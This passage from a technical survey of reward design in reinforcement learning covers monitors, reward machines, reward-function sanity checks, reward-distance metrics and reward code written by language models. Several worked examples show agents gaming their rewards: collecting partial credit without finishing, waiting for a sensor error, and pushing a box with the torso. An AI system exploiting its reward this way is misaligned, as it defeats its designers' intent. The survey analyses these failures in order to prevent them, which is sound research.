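Once the agent violates a safety requirement, the monitor replaces all later rewards with a fixed value of zero or less. A car that runs a red light therefore can't make up for it by arriving early. But because its later rewards no longer depend on what it does, they also give it no reason to stop at the next red light.

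The experiments cover twelve standard environments. The table compares the reward supplied with each environment, a yes/no monitor and a graded monitor. Each figure is a percentage score on a separate measure of task completion, averaged over all training episodes, so it reflects both how fast the agent learned and how well it performed by the end.

| Environment | Supplied reward | Yes/no monitor | Graded monitor |
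|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 99.1 | 4.8 | 94.8 |
| CartPole | 44.7 | 30.9 | 33.3 |
| Mountain Car | 39.8 | 37.0 | 42.3 |
| Pendulum | 74.4 | 45.0 | 72.1 |
| Frozen Lake | 58.9 | 62.2 | 59.0 |
| Cliff Walking | 85.3 | 84.4 | 85.0 |
| Taxi | 71.2 | 46.5 | 52.8 |
| Bipedal Walker | 16.8 | 7.4 | 14.4 |
| Lunar Lander | 57.5 | 43.4 | 45.6 |
| Island Navigation | 96.8 | 76.4 | 76.7 |
| Conveyor Belt | 61.0 | 27.1 | 28.7 |
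| Sokoban | 50.2 | 52.0 | 53.2 |

The graded monitor beat the yes/no monitor in eleven environments, by a wide margin in Acrobot and Pendulum and by less than three points in six others. In Frozen Lake it was about three points behind, although Adalat and Belardinelli say it consistently matches or outperforms the yes/no version. They note that in small grids a distance score ignores obstacles and can draw the agent to the wrong places. The supplied reward was still the best of the three in nine environments. The measure of completion may favour the graded monitor, since for CartPole this measure is the average of the same two graded labels that the monitor uses.

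Partial credit can give a robot a reason not to finish its task. Suppose the coffee robot's labels measure how close it is to the coffee machine and the office. If it scores 0.6 for passing near the machine and then 0.8 for the office, the whole formula has a value of 0.6, although the robot never picked up any coffee. If the monitor gives a reward of 0.6 at every step and a delivery ends the episode, a robot with a discount factor of 0.99 can get a discounted return of 0.6 / 0.01 = 60 by never finishing. A delivery would add a single reward of 1. The designer could avoid this problem by using the graded value as a potential and giving the main reward only for a delivery.

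### Noisy rewards, raw observations and counting

Sometimes the agent isn't given the reward machine and has to infer it from experience, which is difficult when the rewards are noisy. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025), which presents a method first published in 2022, gives the example of a miner who has to find equipment, dig up ore and sell it at a fluctuating price. The same sequence of events can earn a reward of 0.95 one day and 1 the next. An ordinary reward machine can't produce both rewards for the same sequence, so a program that tries to fit one keeps adding states to account for the noise.

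In a *stochastic reward machine*, each transition has a range of possible rewards instead of a single number. The agent starts with a guess at the machine and compares the rewards it receives with those the guess predicts. If a reward differs from the predicted average by more than a known noise limit, the agent first tries to adjust the averages. If that fails, it searches for the smallest machine that fits all runs that contradicted earlier guesses.

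In the mining task, this method reached the best policy faster than one that replayed each surprising run 20 times and averaged the results. In a farming task where the same run rarely happens twice, the replay method got stuck collecting its samples, while the new method succeeded. An earlier method for ordinary reward machines timed out on both tasks. Without noise, all three did equally well.

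The method is guaranteed to find the right average rewards only if noise never hides a real difference between rewards. For example, it can't separate a reward that varies between 0.1 and 0.2 from one that varies between 0 and 1, because a noise range wide enough for the second also covers the first. The method also recovers the reward the agent was given, so if that reward is misspecified, an accurate copy of the machine is misspecified in the same way.

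Krug and Neider remove the need for a labelling function, which has to be written for every environment and be general enough for many tasks but specific enough for each one. In their *symbolic reward machines*, the transitions test the environment's state directly, with conditions such as "x is at least 2 and less than 3". When they gave the agent the finished machine, it learned exactly as well as with an ordinary reward machine, as they expected, because the conditions do the same job as the labels.

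They also had a program infer the machine, including the numbers in its conditions, from the agent's experience. The agent learned an optimal policy in the grid of offices and a good but not optimal one in tasks with continuous positions. In one of these tasks, a car has to climb the right-hand hill, stop in the valley and then climb the left-hand hill. The approach suits states that consist of a few meaningful numbers. For a robot with a camera, no simple condition on individual pixels would mean "holding coffee", so the designer would again need a separate program to recognise it.

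All these machines have a fixed number of states, which limits what they can count. Suppose an agent has to visit A any number of times and then visit B the same number of times. In a machine with 10 states, at least two of the 11 counts from 0 to 10 must lead to the same state. From then on, the machine treats those two counts alike, so it gets one of them wrong. A designer can build a machine that works up to any fixed maximum, but no single machine works for every count.

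Donnelly and colleagues avoid this by using RML, which can store numbers. In their main experiment, the agent visits A, which shows a number N from 1 to 10, then B, then C, and then D exactly N times. Their agent learned the task for every N. A rival method with counters failed when N was above 3, but the researchers had defined its machine only for values up to 3. The comparison therefore shows only that RML takes less work to specify. For values that both methods could handle, a version of the rival that used imagined machine states learned faster than the RML agent.

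If a stored counter can grow without limit, the monitor has infinitely many possible states, and tabular Q-learning is no longer guaranteed to converge. Donnelly and colleagues kept N small in their experiments, so this problem did not arise.

### How much experience the agent needs

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi, 2025) describes an agent that learns from rewards produced by a finite-state machine. With high probability, the agent acts close to optimally on all but a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. This is a stronger guarantee than convergence in the long run, which doesn't tell a designer how long training will take.

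Their method learns the environment and the reward machine separately. Suppose a grid has 225 cells and four moves, the machine has 10 states, and the agent needs 100 tries to learn the result of a move. Learning every combination separately takes 225 × 10 × 4 × 100 = 900,000 tries. Learning the moves once takes 225 × 4 × 100 = 90,000, and learning the machine takes only one observation of each of its states in each cell, or 2,250 more. In Trapasso and colleagues' experiments, the method needed between a tenth and a hundredth as much experience as the methods it was compared with. The guarantee assumes that later rewards are discounted and that the agent sees the machine's state.

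Learning is much harder when the temporal logic has no discounting. In 2021, Cambridge Yang, Michael Littman and Michael Carbin proved that no learning algorithm can give this kind of guarantee for a formula unless some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the formula is true. "Deliver the coffee within 100 steps" meets this condition, but "eventually deliver the coffee" doesn't because it sets no deadline.

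For example, suppose an agent can press two buttons. One opens a door and the other locks it for good, but each press has only a one-in-a-million chance of working. An agent that keeps pressing the correct button is certain to get through eventually. But an agent that trains for 1,000 presses will almost certainly see nothing happen, so it can't tell which button is which. No amount of training fixed in advance is enough for every environment, because the chance can always be smaller.

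Discounting removes the difficulty by making the choice unimportant. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 for getting through the door is worth about 0.0001 at the start, even with the correct button, so the wrong choice loses almost nothing. But the agent is then solving a different problem from the one in the formula. Suppose a slow route always reaches the goal in 100 steps and a fast route reaches it in 10 steps with a probability of 90%. The slow route is better under the formula "eventually reach the goal", but its discounted return is 0.37, compared with 0.81 for the fast route. A discount factor of 0.9999 would correct this case, but the same problem would occur with a long enough slow route.

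Also in 2021, Rajeev Alur and colleagues proved that this is a general obstacle. Some kinds of translation from temporal logic to rewards cannot preserve the best policy in every environment when the environment's probabilities are unknown. They also proved that no learning algorithm can guarantee near-optimal performance after a limited amount of experience for safety requirements such as "always stay on the road". These proofs don't apply if the requirement has a deadline, but the agent's state must then include the time left, which multiplies the number of states.

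### Wrong labels and wrong formulas

A reward machine relies on its labelling function to identify events correctly. One false sensor reading can change the machine's state for the rest of the episode, whereas with an ordinary reward it affects only one step. If a detector wrongly reports that the robot has coffee, the machine moves to u₁ and stays there, and the robot can earn the full reward without delivering any.

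Suppose the detector makes this mistake on 5% of steps, wherever the robot is, and a real trip for coffee takes 40 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the trip is worth about 0.68. Waiting in the office until the detector fails is worth

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.99}{1 - 0.99 \times 0.95} \approx 0.83$$

so the robot does better by waiting. If the detector fails on 0.1% of steps, waiting is worth only 0.09 and the robot fetches the coffee. The reward machine is correct in both cases.

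Published labels can be wrong too. In Adalat and Belardinelli's CartPole example, the cart should stay at position 2. The printed graded label is the current position divided by 2, with no upper limit, so a cart at 2.3 scores 1.15, more than it would score at the goal and outside the range the logic allows. The yes/no label for balance omits the absolute value, so it would count a pole as balanced however far it leans to one side. Both errors may be misprints, and the harm is limited because CartPole normally ends an episode when the pole or cart goes too far.

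The formula can also omit something important. F(c ∧ F o) doesn't mention broken decorations, spilled coffee or people in the corridor, so none of these affect the reward from the machine built from it. Ambadkar (2026), in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, says that coarse or under-specified formulas often limit the practical use of these methods.

More expressive languages don't prevent simple mistakes. In one of Donnelly and colleagues' examples, the agent visits A several times and then B. It should then go to C if it has visited A fewer than three times, and to D otherwise. The printed specification reverses these two branches, so an agent trained on it would have learned to go to the wrong letter every time. Donnelly and colleagues trained no agent on it and used it only to compare the lengths of specifications.

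## Checking a reward function before relying on it

A faulty label or an incomplete formula may go unnoticed until an agent starts behaving strangely. Most designers look for such faults by training an agent and watching it, which is slow and reveals only what one agent did in one environment. They can also examine the reward function directly, using model checking or other methods, some of which need only a few lines of arithmetic.

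### Eight checks on driving rewards

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) proposed eight sanity checks for reward functions and applied them to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. They studied ten of the publications in detail, mostly by writing to the authors for missing information. A reward function that fails any of the first four checks has a fault, while failing one of the last four is only a warning.

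| Check | Question for the designer | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does it reward a way of driving instead of a result? | 13 of 19 |
| Order of preference | Does it rank a clearly worse drive above a better one? | 7 of 9 |
| Risk tolerance | Does it favour driving at a crash rate people would reject? | 9 of 9 |
| Loopholes | Does it encourage bad habits that trained agents show? | No count |
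| Missing attributes | Does it leave out a result that matters? | No count |
| Redundant attributes | Does it count the same result twice? | No count |
| Trial and error | Did the designer tune it until the agent did well? | 8 of 8 |
| Incomplete description | Does the publication omit part of the problem? | 9 of 10 |

The 13 publications that failed the first check rewarded habits such as staying near the middle of the lane, overtaking or steering straight. One penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. MoVEMo's reward for staying in the middle of the lane would also fail the first check. Of the ten publications that Knox and colleagues studied in detail, eight used shaping, and none of the eight separated it from the main reward or offered a guarantee like that of potential-based shaping.

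A penalty for using fuel could also discourage a car from accelerating out of danger. Knox and colleagues reply that people do want to save fuel, so with the right weights a trade between fuel and safety can be an improvement. A central lane position is different because nobody wants it for its own sake. They admit that telling these two kinds of reward apart is partly subjective.

The second check compares a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. The reward function in the 2017 paper on CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, gives 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 points for each km/h of added speed. It deducts 2 points for leaving the lane completely and 0.00002 points for total damage. On a one-kilometre route, a car that reaches 60 km/h, leaves its lane and crashes halfway collects 500 + 3 − 2 = 501 points, while a parked car collects none. Seven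 of the nine reward functions with enough information for this comparison gave the crashing car a higher score, though one of the seven was for a racing video game.

### The crash rate at which driving breaks even

The other two reward functions rank the crash below staying parked, but they may still make it too cheap. The third check finds the crash probability at which driving and staying put have the same expected return. One of the two reward functions comes from a 2018 study of cars turning at junctions. It gives 1 for completing the turn, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every step of 0.2 seconds. Knox and colleagues assume that the turn takes 4 seconds and that a car that never moves runs out of time after 20 seconds. The undiscounted returns are then:

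- for a successful turn, 1 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.8
- for a crash halfway, −10 − 10 × 0.01 = −10.1
- for waiting, −100 × 0.01 = −1

If q is the probability of a crash, driving and waiting are equally good when

$$-1 = (1-q)\times 0.8 + q\times(-10.1), \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = \frac{1.8}{10.9} \approx 0.165$$

Under this reward function, driving is better than waiting even if the car crashes on almost one turn in six. With the discount factor of 0.99 that the study used for training, the break-even crash probability is still about 13%.

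The turn is about 20 metres long, so the car breaks even at one crash every 110 metres. The lowest break-even rate among the nine reward functions is about one crash per kilometre. Knox and colleagues estimate that this is 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk US drivers aged 16 and 17, which implies that those drivers crash about once every 2,000 kilometres. The junction reward would need a collision penalty of about 180,000, instead of 10, to break even at the drivers' rate.

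The comparison is rough because the human figures include only collisions reported to the police, and a junction may be more dangerous per metre than an open road. But such errors would have to be enormous to change the conclusion.

A penalty of 180,000 might teach an agent that drives badly never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that can already drive, or with a small penalty that rises to its true value as the agent improves. The final reward function then has the right risk tolerance, although learning from rewards that range from −180,000 to 1 may still be difficult.

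### The remaining checks

To test for a loophole, the designer can take a drive that includes an unwanted behavior, edit the behavior out and compare the returns of the two versions. If the original has the higher return, the reward function encourages the behavior. Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving literature, perhaps because designers had already noticed them and adjusted their reward functions.

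A reward function for an autonomous car can leave out passengers' comfort, or it can count damage to the car twice by penalising both collisions and repair costs. Even an obvious attribute, such as progress, can be hard to define. If reward is proportional to progress, a taxi that always stops halfway scores the same on average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, although most passengers would prefer the second.

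Knox and colleagues propose expressing all attributes in money so that the designer doesn't have to invent weights. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, which puts the cost of a one-in-a-million risk of death at $11.60. This gives collisions a defensible price, but someone still has to set a price for an unpleasant ride.

Only one of the ten publications fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode. Without all four, other researchers can't calculate returns or perform several of the other checks.

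### Trial and error under observation

All eight driving teams that described their design process had tuned their rewards by trial and error. Booth and colleagues watched 30 people tune rewards this way in the hunger-and-thirst grid world. The researchers called the participants experts because each had used reinforcement learning in research or passed an in-depth course on it. Most were graduate students, and seven were advanced undergraduates.

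In this grid world, food is in one randomly chosen corner and water in another. The agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step and can eat only when it is not thirsty. Its score is the number of steps it spends without hunger, out of 200. In a one-hour session, each participant chose four reward values, a learning algorithm and its settings, then trained at least three agents. The ten best submissions earned a $10 bonus.

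A reward of 1 for every step without hunger would have worked with any of the available algorithms, but 97% of the participants added other rewards. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the submitted reward functions made the intended behaviour optimal, but only 47% did when the two were in opposite corners. The finding that 53% misstated the task comes from the opposite-corner layout.

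One participant gave the agent 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under these rewards is never to eat, even though their ranking of the four conditions looks reasonable. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns 0.3 on most steps. If it sets off for food nine steps away, it has about a 61% chance of becoming thirsty on the way, and it then loses 1 for every step back to the water. While designing their rewards, 83% of participants talked about how good each condition was, but only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time.

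Booth and colleagues also tested whether participants had *overfitted* their reward functions, that is, tuned them to one algorithm at the expense of others. They used three standard algorithms to retrain agents on every reward function each participant had tried. They counted a submission as overfitted if an earlier attempt by the same person did clearly better with at least one algorithm. This was true of 15 of the 22 participants (68%) who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout. One of them abandoned a reward function that trained agents to spend about 28 steps per episode without hunger and submitted one that yielded 0.2.

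This criterion is easy to meet, however, because "clearly better" meant a difference of four steps per episode, and a participant with four reward functions had nine chances to exceed it. The larger experiment, with 5,196 reward functions, is stronger evidence. It compared rankings using *Kendall's tau*, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of items, −1 if they disagree on every pair and 0 if agreements and disagreements balance. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a ranking with a tau of only 0.07 relative to the original, which means the two agreed on about 54% of pairs, hardly more than the 50% expected by chance.

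Knox and colleagues accept trial and error for tuning a separate shaping reward, which is only a learning aid, and for revising the main reward when watching an agent changes the designer's view of what the task should be. They object to redefining the task just because one algorithm learns it poorly.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Judging a reward function by the agent it produces can be misleading. The agent may perform badly under a correct reward because the algorithm failed to learn from it, or perform well under a wrong one because the reward's faults don't matter in the test environment. Suppose a person prefers A to B and B to C, but the reward ranks A first, C second and B last. The agent goes to A and appears to have learned the right goal until A becomes unavailable and it chooses C over B.

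Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, which compares two reward functions without any training. It ignores differences in scale and potential-based shaping, since neither changes the best policy. Let M(s) be the average reward for a move out of state s when the action and next state are random, and let M̄ be the average of M over all states. The first step of EPIC standardises each reward function:

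$$C_R(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma M(s') - M(s) - \gamma \bar{M}$$

Adding a potential changes R and the M terms by amounts that cancel. The second step takes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of moves and converts it into a distance from 0 to 1:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

For example, suppose a robot moves between a depot and a shop. Reward A gives 1 for each trip from the depot to the shop. Reward B adds shaping to Reward A, with a potential of 0 at the depot and 10 at the shop. Reward C gives 1 for each step the robot waits at the shop. The discount factor is 0.9, and all four moves are equally likely.

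| Move | A | B | C | A and B, standardised | C, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot to depot | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.275 | −0.225 |
| Depot to shop | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0.275 | 0.225 |
| Shop to depot | 0 | −10 | 0 | 0.225 | −0.725 |
| Shop to shop | 0 | −1 | 1 | −0.225 | 0.725 |

For the trip from depot to shop, A gives 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.275. B gives 10 + 0.9 × (−5.5) − 5 − 0.9 × (−0.25), which is also 0.275. A and B are identical after standardising, so their distance is 0. A and C have a correlation of −0.38 and a distance of 0.83.

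Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits the harm from optimising the wrong reward. If an agent follows the best policy for reward B, its shortfall under reward A is at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D$$

Here ‖R_A‖₂ is the typical size of reward A, and K, which is 1 at best, measures how well the chosen set of moves covers what the two best policies do. The bound is loose. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards of 1 or −1, no policy's return can be more than 200 below another's, yet even with K = 1 the bound exceeds 200 once the distance is above 0.125.

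Measuring the distance between two reward functions can miss a serious fault if the sampled moves rarely reach the places where the rewards differ. Gleave and colleagues built a maze reward called Mirage that matches the true reward everywhere except near one rarely visited spot, where it is higher than at the real goal. Over the moves of a randomly acting agent, Mirage was only 0.017 from the true reward, closer than a learned reward at 0.036. But agents trained on Mirage scored −30.4, while those trained on the learned reward scored −5.5, almost as well as those trained on the true one. Measuring over a mix of an expert's moves and random ones raised Mirage's distance to 0.397 and revealed the fault.

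Wide coverage has a drawback for learned rewards, because EPIC's averages include moves that can't happen, such as jumping across the maze in one step. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward has not been trained on such moves and may give them inaccurate values.

### STARC

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) object in *STARC* that EPIC's bound depends on the size of the reward values rather than on the difference in return between the best and worst policies. Shaping can make the values arbitrarily large without increasing that difference.

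STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances that also ignore a further harmless difference. If pressing a button wins half the time, a reward of 2 for winning has the same effect on average as a reward of 1 for pressing the button. STARC treats the two as equal, and its distance is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. If reward 2 ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁, the loss under reward 1 from switching to π₂ satisfies

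$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2) \;\le\; U\,\big(\max_\pi J_1-\min_\pi J_1\big)\; d(R_1,R_2)$$

where U is a constant. A matching lower bound ensures that a large distance always means a large possible loss. Skalse, Howe and colleagues had proved in 2022 that almost any imperfect proxy can mislead in some cases, and STARC adds a limit on how badly. But the designer needs to know U to turn a distance into an actual limit on the loss.

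Skalse and colleagues tested 223 distance measures on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random environments with 32 states. The correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for the comparable version of STARC. For a simulated robot arm, however, they had to estimate the distance from samples. They got 0.90 for a shaped copy of the true reward, whose real distance is 0, and 1.71 for the opposite of the true reward. Such estimates can rank candidate rewards but can't show that any of them is safe.

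The STARC distance between two reward functions depends on how the environment responds to actions, so the designer must measure it again if the agent moves to a different environment. EPIC avoids this but gives a weaker guarantee. Both methods also require a second reward function that the designer trusts, which researchers with a benchmark have but someone writing a reward for a new task usually doesn't.

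### A person's ranking as the reference

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use a person's judgement as the reference instead. The person compares pairs of recorded behaviours, and the program checks which behaviour in each pair has the higher return. The *trajectory alignment coefficient* is Kendall's tau between the two sets of answers:

$$\sigma = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X)(P+Q+Y)}}$$

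P is the number of pairs on which the person's preference and the returns agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs with equal returns on which the person has a preference, and Y is the number with different returns on which the person has none.

In their example, a successful drive returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes otherwise has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward function therefore ranks this policy above staying parked, while most people would rank it below. The two rankings match on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67.

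Knox and colleagues' third check tests for this fault, but the coefficient doesn't show how serious it is. A reward function that ranked staying parked above a successful drive, but ranked the other five pairs as the person did, would also score 0.67, even though the policy that maximizes it would be never to drive. The designer has to look at the pairs themselves to see what is wrong.

Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for the hunger-and-thirst task. Without the coefficient, 65% of their choices were the function that trained better agents, compared with 93% when they could see it. The "expert" ranking of 12 behaviours came from the task's own score, so it contained no human errors.

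A second study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), was closer to real design work. Eleven practitioners set eight reward weights from scratch for a simulated moon lander. One of the researchers had watched 148 pairs of landings and chosen the better landing in each pair. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time if the designer had seen the coefficient and 20% of the time otherwise.

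The unaided group had only five people. Its average of 20% and standard error of 20 points imply that one person's reward worked almost perfectly and the other four people's rewards hardly worked. The difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but one more success among the unaided designers would have doubled their average. The coefficient also saved little work, as participants adjusted their weights an average of 44 times with it and 50 times without it.

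Muslimani and colleagues therefore had a program choose the weights by maximising a smoothed version of the coefficient. When the program used the 148 comparisons, the resulting agents landed on the pad 70% of the time. Agents trained with the standard method of learning from preferences did so 50% of the time, but the difference was not statistically significant. Agents trained with the lander's usual reward did so 100% of the time. A high coefficient on the comparisons used to choose the weights is not an independent check, so the designer needs to keep some comparisons back for testing.

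Like EPIC with Mirage, the coefficient covers only the behaviours in the recordings, and training may produce one that nobody recorded. Muslimani and colleagues recommend varied recordings, for example from agents partly trained on different reward functions. In their small grid world, 12 recordings gave nearly the same results as 1,200, but a car on public roads can fail in many more ways.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

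Since no check covers every situation, the agent could also be cautious about its own reward function. This is the aim of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' inverse reward design. To interpret the written reward, the agent considers many possible true rewards. It assumes that the designer was more likely to write this one if the true reward rates the resulting behaviour highly:

$$P(\text{written}\mid\text{true}) \;\propto\; \exp\!\big(\beta\, J_{\text{true}}(\pi_{\text{written}})\big)$$

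Here π_written is the policy that the written reward produces in the training environment, and J_true is that policy's return under the possible true reward. A larger β means more trust in the designer's skill. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward.

Suppose a designer writes a driving reward for a town that never has ice. A true reward that penalises ice by 50 points and one that ignores ice would lead to the same driving there, so the written reward gives no evidence about which is correct. The agent therefore remains unsure how to value ice, even though the written reward gives ice a value of zero.

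Suppose a short cut over ice saves 5 points. If the penalty exists, an agent that takes the short cut scores 5 − 50 = −45. An agent that plans for the worst plausible reward therefore takes the long way round. An agent that averages over the possibilities, and gives the penalty a 5% chance of existing, expects 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 45 = 2.5 points from the short cut and takes it. The agent's caution therefore comes from both its uncertainty and its planning for the worst case.

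Booth and colleagues see their study as support for this approach, because many participants wrote rewards that worked in the easy layout and failed in the hard one. But 17% of the rewards failed even in the easy layout, and an agent that trusted those designers would draw the wrong conclusions. The agent must also recognise ice as new. But if it treats everything new as a possible danger, it may refuse to drive over a freshly painted road marking.

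### Tests in place of a written reward

Software developers often write tests before they write the program. *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (Yu, Wu and Ke, 2026) applies this idea to agents. The designer writes two kinds of test, both applied to a whole run instead of a single step. A *pass-fail test* checks a requirement, such as "the car arrives within ten minutes". An *indicative test* returns a number, such as the distance still to go, which helps the agent improve before it can pass. The goal is a policy whose runs pass every pass-fail test.

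Training still needs a reward, so the program learns one:

1. The agent collects some runs, and the program applies all the tests to them.
2. The program compares runs in pairs and decides which is closer to passing everything. Pass-fail results come first, and passing more tests or harder tests counts as closer. Indicative results come after that.
3. A neural network learns to turn the indicative results into a return that agrees with these comparisons.
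4. A second network divides the return among the individual steps, and the agent trains on the resulting rewards.

A run counts as good enough once it passes all the tests, and the designer never sets a weight between speed and comfort. Yu and colleagues report that their agents matched or outperformed agents with hand-written rewards on the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated control tasks.

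They also prove that training can't move the policy further from the set of fully successful policies, provided that runs closer to full success never get lower returns. But the program can't measure this closeness without a description of a fully successful run, which isn't available in advance. The comparison rules in step 2 are a substitute and can be wrong. Suppose the tests require a car to arrive, avoid collisions, drive smoothly and obey the speed limit. A parked car passes three of the four. A car that arrives safely but brakes hard once and briefly speeds passes only two. Counting passes therefore ranks the parked car closer to success, even though the other car needs only small corrections.

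Separating requirements from guidance should make some errors easier to find. A designer can read a list of tests and notice that none covers pedestrians, an omission that is harder to see in a weighted sum.

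## Reward functions written by language models

A designer who can recognise success still needs a reward function that an agent can learn from. Since 2023, researchers have had language models write these functions as program code. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) generates dense rewards from a goal stated in ordinary language. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) adds an automatic search that trains agents on the code and then has the language model revise it. This search automates the trial and error that most human designers rely on.

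### One round of the search

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) shows an actual run of Eureka on a task from Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The arm has to press a button, and one round goes as follows:

1. The language model reads a description of the task and writes eight candidate reward functions. It doesn't see the reference reward, which is the one supplied with the benchmark.
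2. A program checks that each candidate runs without errors. All eight pass.
3. An agent trains on each candidate for a million steps.
4. The program measures how often each trained policy presses the button. The best policy succeeds 89% of the time and the worst never does.
5. Eureka keeps the best candidate and shows the language model how each of its parts, such as the rewards for reaching and pressing, changed during training. The model then writes revised versions for the next round.

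In the original experiments, Ma and colleagues used GPT-4 and ran five rounds of 16 candidates. A large batch protects against faulty code. If half of all candidates failed to run, the chance of all 16 in a round failing would be 1 in 65,536. When Ma and colleagues left out the details about each part of the reward function and gave the language model only the task score, average performance on one set of tasks fell by 28.6%.

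They print an example for a robot hand that has to turn an object to a target orientation. Let u be the error in orientation, d the distance from the object to the nearest fingertip, and ω the object's speed of rotation. The revised reward is

$$R = 0.5\,e^{-30u} + 0.3\,e^{-10d} - 0.2\,P, \qquad P = \begin{cases} e^{-5(\omega-0.5)} & \text{if } \omega > 0.5\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The first draft added d, so the hand earned more reward by keeping its fingers away from the object. The revision corrects this, since the second term is largest when d is 0. But the new penalty for fast rotation, P, also seems to be the wrong way round. It is about 0.61 at a speed of 0.6 and 0.0006 at a speed of 2, so the penalty shrinks as the object spins faster above the threshold. Eureka has no step that would catch this. It keeps whichever reward function trains the highest-scoring policy, whether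 or not every term makes sense.

Training takes the most computing time. In the experiments for *A Bird's-Eye View*, a search on HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid robot, averaged about 24 hours on a high-end graphics processor. Some methods therefore screen candidates more strictly. CARD, a 2025 method, stores recordings of earlier attempts and rejects any candidate that doesn't score the successes above the failures. *EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) evaluates rewards for robot navigation in three progressive stages to limit the computing time spent on training.

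Simple screening may catch little when the language model is strong. In some trials, *A Bird's-Eye View* required each candidate reward function to give an expert's run a higher reward than a random policy's. This check rejected none of roughly 600 candidates.

### Where the score comes from

Eureka needs a program that measures success, which a benchmark's developers have already written. It then searches for a reward function that trains agents to do well on that measure, so it addresses how agents learn rather than how to work out what people want. Ma and colleagues report that Eureka's rewards outperformed expert-written ones on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. Eureka had an advantage over the fixed expert rewards because each search tried 80 candidates against the same score that later decided the comparison. However, the training settings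 had been chosen to suit the experts' rewards.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a task's score may not match what people want, and that open-ended tasks may have no score at all. In one experiment, a person watched a humanoid run and described what to improve, and the language model used these comments to revise the reward. The resulting humanoid ran slightly slower than the one trained on Eureka's best-scoring reward, but a large majority of 20 people preferred it.

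Text2Reward can also use a person's comments on videos. REvolve, a 2025 method for tasks such as driving, has people choose between pairs of videos and ranks the reward functions by those choices. Both methods need people to keep watching videos during the search.

Lee and colleagues' Reward Design Agent uses a vision-language model instead of people to evaluate trained policies. The system first splits an instruction into subtasks, such as "place both hands on the rear face of the box". It then trains a policy on each candidate reward function and records several runs. The model scores each subtask from 0 to 1 and explains why. The system keeps the candidate with the highest average score and uses the explanations to revise both the subtasks and the reward code.

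In the package task, one policy moved the box by leaning its torso against it. The system responded by multiplying the reward for pushing by the smaller of the two hand-contact readings. If the left hand's reading is 0.8 and the right hand's is 0, the average is 0.4 but the smaller reading is 0, so the policy gets no reward for pushing. Over several rounds, the policy's alignment with the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1. The box had been reaching its target since early in the search, so nobody could have detected the problem from a success score alone.

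Across four humanoid tasks, the Reward Design Agent had an average alignment score of 0.70, compared with 0.47 for Eureka, although Eureka had a slightly higher success rate. GPT-4.1, a vision-language model, assigned the alignment scores. It could miss the same problems as GPT-5, the vision-language model that guided the search, so the result is weaker evidence than human ratings would be.

A language model can also write the measure of success. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, call Eureka's dependence on a human-made measure its key limitation. Their system, LEARN-Opt, derives its own measures from a written description of the machine and the task. It matched or outperformed Eureka in their experiments, but the average candidate failed, so a designer has to run the search several times.

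| Method | What ranks the candidates | What the designer has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | A benchmark score | An existing program measures success correctly |
| REvolve, original version | People's choices between videos | People can see which behaviour is better |
| Reward Design Agent | A vision-language model's subtask scores | The instruction covers what matters and the video shows it |
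| LEARN-Opt | Measures written by a language model | The description is complete and the measures match it |

The designer still has to express the intended objective in the benchmark score or the instruction. Omitting a requirement from either can lead to the same failures as omitting a term from a hand-written reward.

### Comparing the methods on equal terms

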